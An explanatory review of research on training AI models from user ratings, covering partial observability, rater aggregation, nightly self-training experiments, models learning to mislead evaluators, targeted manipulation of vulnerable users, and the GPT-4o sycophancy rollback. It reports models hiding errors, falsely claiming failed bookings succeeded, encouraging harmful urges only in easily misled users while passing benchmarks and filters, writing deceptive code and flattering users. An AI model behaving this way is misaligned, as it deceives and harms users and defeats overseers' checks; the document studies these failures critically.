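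Modeling what raters can see and working backwards from their ratings sometimes fails to recover the true scores, even with unlimited ratings and perfect knowledge of the raters' beliefs. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The ratings therefore depend only on the average of the two cases' true scores, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each case is. If the rater considers them equally likely, true scores of 11 for both cases produce the same feedback as 1 when the agent would have shown an error and 21 when it would have hidden one. A developer who inferred the second pair would train the agent to hide errors.

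In general, the true scores cannot be recovered if a different set of scores would leave every comparison between pieces of evidence unchanged. The different set must be possible as sums of rewards for individual steps, and it must differ by more than the same constant added to every score. In the example with the overly detailed log, no such set exists, so the ratings contain enough information to recover the true scores. Lang and colleagues also show that in such cases, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred scores.

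The researchers tested the remedy with a simulated rater in four cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action. Accounting for what the rater could see led to the best action in three of them. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that the ratings would be ambiguous, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. Real raters would be harder to model because their beliefs differ and they do not calculate expected scores over everything that might have happened.

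Lang and colleagues focus mainly on agents that do part of their work out of sight, but they point out that a rater who sees everything without fully understanding it may also miss a falsehood. The person who asked about warfarin read the whole reply but did not know how the two drugs interact. Their rating therefore depended on how likely they thought the reply was to be right, and a thousand people with the same belief would have rated it the same way.

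### Scoring raters without an answer key

If some users know more than others, a developer might try to identify them and give their ratings more weight. Statisticians have methods for doing this without knowing any of the correct answers. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the best-known one, which estimates the correct answers and each rater's error rates together. A simple version for yes-or-no questions starts with the majority answer to each question and estimates each rater's accuracy from how often they agree with it. It then takes a new vote in which a rater with estimated accuracy a has weight log [a/(1 − a)], and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

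The method works well if some raters are careless and the others make independent mistakes, but it goes wrong if most raters make the same mistake. Suppose nine users and a pharmacist rate answers to 100 questions about medicines. The pharmacist is right every time. All nine users are right on 60 questions and share a misconception on the other 40. The majority answer matches the users on all 100 questions, so the method estimates that they are perfectly accurate and that the pharmacist is right 60% of the time. It then gives the pharmacist less weight, and repeating the calculation produces the same estimates.

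Ratings alone cannot correct this, because any explanation of them fits equally well if every answer is reversed and every rater's accuracy a is replaced by 1 − a. The method has to choose between the two explanations by assuming that raters are mostly right. It also needs several people to rate the same items and each person to rate many items. Most chatbot users leave few ratings, usually on replies that nobody else has seen.

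Prelec and colleagues' method works with only one question and can select a minority answer. They ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In their example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes because it is a large and famous city. They expect nearly everyone to agree, while the few who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be in the minority. The average predicted vote for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, so "no" is more popular than predicted and the method selects it.

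In theory, this works because people's predictions reflect both possible answers. Suppose people know that 60% would answer yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. They don't know which is the case, so they predict a percentage somewhere in between. The actual percentage is 60%, which is lower than they predicted, so the answer is no.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge.

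Provably, no formula based only on people's answers and confidence ratings can always find the correct answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. For example, two-thirds of people might answer yes to each of two questions, with a confidence of 2/3, while the rest answer no, with a confidence of 5/6. The correct answer could still be yes to one question and no to the other. A formula based only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore cannot always find the correct answer either.

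Asking users to predict how many others will approve could help if enough of them are well informed. Suppose 90% of the people who see the advice about ibuprofen approve of it and expect 97% to approve. The other 10% know about the interaction and expect 90% to approve. Actual approval is 90%, which is lower than the average prediction of 96.3%, so the method correctly rejects the advice.

But Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot do better than the information people have. If nobody who sees the reply knows about the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen, everyone approves. The actual vote of 100% is then above the 97% they predicted, so the method classifies the dangerous advice as correct. A pharmacist would know to disapprove, but pharmacists rarely need to ask a chatbot this question.

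## Experiments that train on the approval of people who cannot check

A company with a chatbot usually knows which answers its users liked, but not which were right. Researchers need to know both to measure how training on approval affects accuracy. They therefore choose tasks that a computer can check, such as making a purchase or writing a short program. They train a model on approval instead of the computer's check, then compare its approval ratings with the results of the check.

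### A small model that trains every night

Kongsilp ran this kind of test on models small enough to run on a phone, versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. In each simulated day, the model attempted 30 tasks. A judge then picked the attempts worth learning from, and at night the model trained to reproduce them, along with recent examples from earlier nights. The runs differed mainly in which judge they used.

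In some runs, the judge was the benchmark score, a verified outcome. In others, the model reviewed its own attempts, with or without the user's comments. Other runs used a reader, a separate small model that was given the user's request and reaction but not the work. The reader's weights stayed fixed, so training could not change how it judged reactions. If a reaction seemed unclear, the reader left it out of training, which is called abstention.

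Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products in this version. The model reads a request, searches, browses and has 15 steps to buy something. The benchmark scores the purchase by how well it matches the request. There were normally five runs for each judge. A regular exam scored the model from 0 to 100 on 50 tasks that were never used in training.

The exam mostly measured whether the model finished a purchase at all. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of exam tasks. After two weeks of training on verified outcomes, it did so in 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before (they scored an average of 63 out of 100, down from 67). In a run that collapsed, the model had stopped buying. Kongsilp acknowledges that the results may therefore not carry over to subtler skills.

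Training on verified outcomes raised the exam score from about 13 to 62 within a week, and it stayed there. Runs in which the model judged itself began well and then declined. They averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14 without the user's comments, and 45 and then 23 with them. Kongsilp then ran five new self-judging runs with comments for a year, and they ended at an average of 5. In self-judging runs, between 17% and 47% of the attempts the model accepted were failures.

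### Thanks for trying

The reader did better than self-judgment at first, when the simulated shopper said one fixed sentence for each kind of outcome. Kongsilp then made the shopper more lifelike. If the model bought nothing, the shopper gave up half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise said nothing. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote the shopper's messages as someone chatty, blunt, picky or polite.

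With an improved version of the reader, trained on about 48,000 reactions labelled by a larger model, three of the five runs with this shopper fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57. In one case, the shopper had asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this reaction 100 out of 100 with 92% confidence, so the model trained on this failed attempt. Each of the three runs that fell had accepted between one and three polite goodbyes of this kind on the first night.

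Using a larger model to read the reactions would not necessarily have solved the problem. The labelling model had 32 billion parameters and had written some of the reactions as difficult examples, yet it labelled half of its own politely unhappy messages and half of its sarcastic ones as approval.

Kongsilp's final version of the reader first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and abstains on sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the version before it. But it also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances, such as "that works", down from 70%.

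After two weeks, four of the five runs with this reader were between 53 and 60, close to the 63 for runs trained on verified outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night. Kongsilp then extended the runs to 60 days. The other four dropped to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, while training on verified outcomes still gave about 62.

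Training on failed attempts doesn't easily explain this slow decline, because only 2% to 10% of the attempts that the four runs accepted were failures. A lack of examples may explain it, since these runs accepted only about two attempts a day, while the runs with verified outcomes accepted about 20. However, runs with the first version of the reader had learned from even fewer examples and mostly kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp proposes testing this explanation by limiting a run with verified outcomes to two examples a day, but has not run the experiment.

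### Customers who cannot see the database

The shoppers in WebShop knew what the model had bought, so the mistakes came from misreading the shoppers. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, the customer did not know what the model had done. The test uses τ²-bench, in which the model plays an agent who changes bookings and orders under a written policy, and Gemini plays the customer. The benchmark measures success by the final state of a database, but the customer sees only the conversation.

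In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights, and the agent did not complete the task. The customer thanked the agent and signed off with "C'est parfait". The reader classified this as approval with 99% confidence, which was correct because the customer was satisfied.

Over 30 days, the reader accepted 232 conversations by the 1.7B model, of which only 47 had succeeded, and 212 by the 0.6B model, of which 42 had succeeded. About 80% of the accepted conversations were therefore failures. Before training, the 1.7B model completed 25% of the airline tasks and 11% of the retail tasks in its exam, so at the start, conversations picked at random might have been nearly as good a set of examples.

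The reactions were a better guide to success in retail conversations than in airline ones. Before any training, Kongsilp had the reader judge 292 conversations. In retail, it found approval after 50% of the successes and 6% of the failures. If only 11 conversations in 100 succeed, those rates give about five or six approved successes and about five approved failures, so nearly half of the approved examples would still be failures. In airline conversations, the reader found approval after 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures. This may be partly because some airline tasks require the agent to refuse what the customer wants.

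Kongsilp trained both sizes of model on airline and retail conversations, with three runs for each judge. The exam also covered telecom, which the model never practised. These are the average shares of exam tasks completed on day 0 and day 30:

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, verified outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% |
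| 1.7B, customer reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% |
| 0.6B, verified outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 21% → 13% |
| 0.6B, customer reactions | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 21% → 15% |

False approval can't account for all of the fall from 23% to 4%, the most striking result, because training on verified outcomes also lowered the overall score, to 13%. The examples in those runs were all correct, but about three quarters came from airline tasks, where small models succeed more often, and the larger model seems to have improved there while losing ability elsewhere. Kongsilp offers this as an observation and did not test it. There was also no control run without training on this benchmark, so each comparison is with the model's own starting score.

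The difference between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The gap is much clearer on airline tasks, where all three 1.7B runs trained on verified outcomes ended at 35%, while those trained on reactions ended at 6%, 0% and 0%. The exams were small, with 20 airline tasks and 40 in each of the other areas, and Kongsilp regards changes of less than about 10 points as noise. The smaller model finished slightly higher with customer reactions than with verified outcomes, though by less than that margin.

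Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those that accepted more failures tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation is partly circular, since a model that has stopped buying produces only failures for a judge to accept. The first night gives better evidence because all the runs start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reader, seven accepted a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, twelve ended at 28 or higher, and one, which never learned anything, ended at 6.

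In the shop, the model got a second try after a rejected attempt under every judge except the verified outcome. Successful second tries became extra training examples, which may account for some of the difference between judges. The final reader also had an advantage in the shop, because the labelling instructions behind it included an example almost identical to the goodbye about the loafers. It had no such advantage in the customer-service test, because Kongsilp did not design that test's customer.

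The study is a preprint by a single author. The company Decentralized Science funded it and owns its intellectual property, though the code and data are public.

### Evaluators with a few minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from models before and after training. The models are old and small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters each, but the experiment is still one of the few to measure human approval and correctness separately.

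One task was to answer a question about a long passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens, by choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice. The 35 evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes, which is too short for most people to read it. They could therefore hardly check answers that they could have checked with more time. The other task was to write a program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

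These evaluators did not supply the training signal. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate experiments. One was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because their evaluators tended to write only two or three simple tests. The reward correlated with a human evaluator's verdict almost as well as a second evaluator's verdict did (0.59, compared with 0.63).

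The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning and had evaluators judge answers to 250 questions for each task, without telling them which version had written each answer.

| | Reading, reward from similar judgments | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
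| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With one of the reward models, evaluators did worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds versus 540).

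The evaluators' explanations show what persuaded them. On the reading questions, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. In one case, it produced statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, which persuaded the evaluator to agree. It also defended the same answer throughout an argument, whereas the original model sometimes switched to defending the other answer.

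The trained model's programs were harder to read and avoided the mistakes that evaluators look for first. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's hidden tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the hidden tests, but the evaluator rejected it because its mistake was easy to find, so a rating based on these judgments would have rewarded the worse program.

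To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training, rewarding only correctness. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. On the reading questions, the explanations were often unconvincing even when the answers were right, so many evaluators said they were unsure. A user might well have given those correct answers a thumbs-down.

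The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the new programs.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the reading experiment and found that its code left out most of the information needed to answer the questions. Readers could not have learned this from the original paper.

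The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could not reward an answer for being correct. The model in training received the story, but the code cut it so short that around 87% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question, according to a check with GPT-4o. The model therefore usually had to guess, and could then raise its reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

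They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, because the original could not read texts that long, and had it reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but went back to the incomplete story, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the full story accounted for most of the improvement. Because both models received it at once, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from better-informed rewards and how much from better-informed answers.

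The original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention this limit and presents the training as standard practice. This objection is persuasive, because a developer who trains a model to answer questions about a document would normally let the model read the document.

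The flawed version is still relevant to user feedback because its reward model never saw the story, much like a user who asks about a contract they haven't read. Training on this reward made the model's arguments more convincing to real people but its answers no more accurate. The experiment can't show whether training for approval would have led the model to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, because it mostly lacked the relevant knowledge, which a deployed chatbot often has.

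The criticism is narrower than its title may suggest. Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading task with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they did not retrain that model without the limits. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll had helped lead an earlier experiment on that danger.

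### Users who are easier to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model directly on the ratings of simulated users. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already undergone safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, updated the model with KTO, and used the new version to produce the next round of conversations. They repeated this until ratings stopped improving.

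In one setting, users asked the model to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see that. They tended to react badly if the model mentioned an error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Lang and colleagues' theory includes a similar case, a hidden installation failure, but here the model learned the behaviour in training.

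The other settings involved advice. Some users asked about politics and liked replies that agreed with them. Others asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In a setting that resembled therapy, users described a strong urge to drink, gamble, steal or become violent, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. The model learned to encourage these urges within a few rounds of training. Similar training also caused bad behavior in larger models from another family, Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion parameters.

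Most people in distress would presumably not give a high rating to a chatbot that encouraged them to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which only some users were easy to mislead and the rest gave higher ratings to sound advice. The model could read a short profile of each user's history and character traits, as a chatbot with a memory feature might. Even when only 2% of users were easy to mislead, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. These users' profiles usually hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without that hint.

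The formula for training with a KL penalty in the previous section helps to explain why such a small group matters. It applies to each conversation separately. If the model can tell from the profile what kind of user is asking, the best reply for the training score depends on how that kind of user would rate it, and the number of such users doesn't appear in the formula. (KTO only approximates this, and a rare group also provides fewer examples to learn from.)

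A developer might notice little. Suppose, for example, that easily misled users rate encouragement at 9 and sound advice at 5, while other users rate encouragement at 2 and sound advice at 7.

| What the model does | Rating from the 2% | Rating from the 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 5 | 7 | 6.96 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

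Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the average rating, so training would quickly eliminate that behaviour. Encouraging only the 2% raises the average by 0.08, which looks like an ordinary small improvement. A reviewer who then read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful behaviour.

Standard tests also failed to detect the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The scores often changed little even when all the users in training were easy to mislead, and when only 2% were, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Benchmark questions don't include the kind of user profile that triggers the behaviour.

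A model has less opportunity to do this with paid raters, because it normally has no information about the person who will rate its reply. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't adjust to each one. A user, however, reveals a good deal about themselves when asking for help, and then rates the answer.

### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues added public safety data to each round of training. Even at 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the model had become safer.

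The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they tried keeping the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the blatantly harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned to produce them from borderline conversations that had passed.

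With the booking tool, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success. The model then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter had trouble recognising as harmful. This was arguably worse, because users would eventually discover that they had no reservation, but might never suspect anything was wrong if the model had talked them out of the trip.

The researchers also let a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so reading the reasoning would not have been a reliable way to catch the problem. Written reasoning also may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so it is weak evidence of any strategy behind the advice.

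### How much depends on simulated people

In all of these studies, training on approval that couldn't distinguish success from failure didn't reliably produce more successes. Kongsilp's customers didn't know whether the agent had changed their booking, the users in Williams and colleagues' booking test didn't know that the tool had failed, and the reward models for the reading questions didn't have the story. Training signals based on better information usually led to better results, though not in all of Kongsilp's customer-service tests.

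The size of the problem is much less certain. None of these experiments trained a deployed model on its own users' reactions. Wen and colleagues had real people judge the answers but trained the model on an automatic reward. Kongsilp's figure of 80% depends on how readily Gemini says thank you when it plays a customer. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some of their users easy to mislead, so their 2% figure shows that a small group can be enough, but not how large that group is in real life. They acknowledge that some of their other assumptions were artificial, such as a booking tool that never worked and users who had a good experience after taking harmful advice. Simulated people can also differ from real ones in unintended ways, as the simulated patients did in Bean and colleagues' medical trial.

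A later experiment has the same limitation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win sales, votes and social media engagement from simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more, despite instructions to the models to stay truthful. The abstract gives no starting rates, so the 188.6% increase could be from a very low level. It also doesn't specify whether the audiences could check any of the claims, so the figures can't show whether checking would have kept the models honest.

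Real customers may be less polite than simulated ones, and they have more ways to discover a mistake. Someone who thanks an airline's chatbot for saying it cancelled a flight will probably look for a confirmation email, and may come back angry the next day when there isn't one. By then, a system that trains every night would have trained on the customer's thanks as positive feedback.

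## Approval and harm in products already in use

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people so heavily. The users were real, unlike the simulated ones in most of the experiments. But OpenAI didn't design the update as an experiment, so it is much harder to tell what caused the flattery.

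### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI explained the failure first in a short statement and then, on 2 May, in a longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company tests many small training changes separately and combines the promising ones into a single model. This time the combined changes included better use of user feedback, fresher data, and changes to memory, the feature that lets the chatbot draw on a user's earlier conversations.

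During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply with several reward signals, which cover whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI still says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it gives no similar reason for trusting a thumbs-up.

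Before the release, the combined model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model. But these tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they largely measured the same judgment that had gone into the reward, as Meta's test of hearts did.

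Experienced staff at OpenAI also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users who had tried it responded well. OpenAI later said this was the wrong call.

Users' approval also helped to select the model, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. If the more flattering candidates were also more popular, choosing the winner of such a test would favour flattery even if training did not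 reward thumbs-up ratings.

The two sources differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but the employees' account makes the decision look much worse.

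The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How much the ratings contributed

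In its first statement, OpenAI wrote without qualification that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It was more careful in its second account, where it stated as fact that it had added the new signal, combined it with other changes, and got a noticeably more sycophantic model, but called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment". OpenAI believed that changes which had each looked beneficial may together have caused the sycophancy by weakening the primary reward signal, which had been limiting it. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so it probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

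An invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone can together cause harm. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while a new signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If the new signal makes up 15% of the total reward, the frank reply still wins, by 0.585 to 0.545. If a second change gives another 15% to a signal with the same scores, the flattering reply wins by 0.59 to 0.57, although a developer who tested either change alone would have seen nothing wrong. Training can turn even a slight advantage like this into a large change in behaviour.

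In this example, removing either change would restore the frank reply, so it makes little sense to assign each a share of the flattery. To learn how much the ratings mattered in the real update, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left out one change and compare them, but it reports no such comparison in either account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more certain about the cause. They report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but they don't describe a test that would rule out the other changes.

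The new reward cannot have been the only source of flattery in ChatGPT, because OpenAI first added it in April and the version from late March was already flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI still went back to the March version because it wanted to keep that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. The company may already have been using ratings in other ways in March.

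### Reports of serious harm

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March 2025 and died in April. The reporters write that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents filed a wrongful-death lawsuit in August, and by November OpenAI faced five such suits. The suits' claims about what caused the deaths are allegations.

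These cases do not show that training on thumbs-up data injured anyone. HH was in use for only a few days, but many of the troubling conversations went on for weeks or months, and Raine's began before HH was released. Nobody has published how the people in these cases rated their conversations.

The cases show why a developer should be careful about treating frequent use as a sign of success. Some of the people in crisis used a chatbot for many hours every day, which would have improved any measure of returning users. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more. Either way, the hours a person spends with a chatbot are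 poor evidence that it is good for them.

In the week of the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not give a new weight for the thumbs-up data or say that it would stop training on it.

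In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists who compared it with the earlier model found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI also began to let customers choose the chatbot's personality, which is a sensible way to handle tone because tone is a matter of taste, but customers who choose a friendly tone aren't asking for worse advice.

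### People who were told they were right

ChatGPT's flattery in April was easy to ridicule. When one user mockingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". Approval that sounds reasonable is a bigger problem for training on ratings, because users may mistake it for a fair judgment.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, studied how often chatbots approve of what people do. They gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. They also gave the models 6,560 statements describing harmful conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's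 signature onto a document. Among replies that took a clear side, 47% endorsed the conduct.

Cheng and colleagues left most replies out of the main calculation behind that last figure because those replies took no clear side. A typical model gave a clear verdict on about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed the conduct in roughly a tenth of all its replies. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

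The researchers then tested how this kind of approval affects people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. Under hidden instructions, one version of the chatbot treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The other two experiments asked people to imagine themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. One also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

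These are the estimated effects of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
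| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the approving chatbot more. In the live chat, trust in its competence was 8% higher and trust in its integrity was 9% higher. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants wrote a message to the other person involved. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

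People rated the reply lower when told that an AI had written it than when they believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how far people felt in the right or how willing they were to make amends. A developer who made a chatbot less effusive could therefore leave most of the harm in place.

The comparison has an important weakness, which Cheng and colleagues partly acknowledge. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. A higher rating for the approving chatbot may therefore partly reflect annoyance with the disapproving one, which had instructions to find fault whatever the user had done. This matters most in the live chat, where nobody knew who had been in the wrong. The disapproving chatbot may have talked some participants into apologies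 they didn't owe. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of distorted judgment because the Reddit community had reached a verdict on them, though that is only one online community's opinion. All three experiments also measured what people intended soon after a single exchange, not what they later did.

According to the preprint, participants used words like "objective" and "fair" about equally often for the approving chatbot and the other version. They heard only their own side of the conflict, and the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Whoever was right in the conflict, people who can't tell an impartial judgment from a repetition of their own opinion can't rate a reply lower for repeating it.

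### Ratings of real conversations

Real ratings point the same way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where the two lead researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could leave people worse able to run their own lives, which they call disempowerment potential, and divided it into three types:

- Reality distortion, in which the chatbot encourages false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against the user.
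- Value judgment distortion, in which the user lets the chatbot decide moral questions, such as whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion, in which the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that the chatbot has written.

A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each type as none, mild, moderate or severe in the rest. No researcher read users' conversations without permission. Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 showed severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgment distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

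Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. This probably makes the classifier sound more accurate than it was, because the scale has only four levels. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The researchers also warn against treating their rates as precise.

To measure users' approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, for all three types of harm. The same pattern appeared across topics, which suggests that topic doesn't explain it. The researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a better reply, and people who rate conversations are not typical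 of all users. The result is still a concern for anyone who trains on these ratings, because the higher approval of these conversations would be part of the training data.

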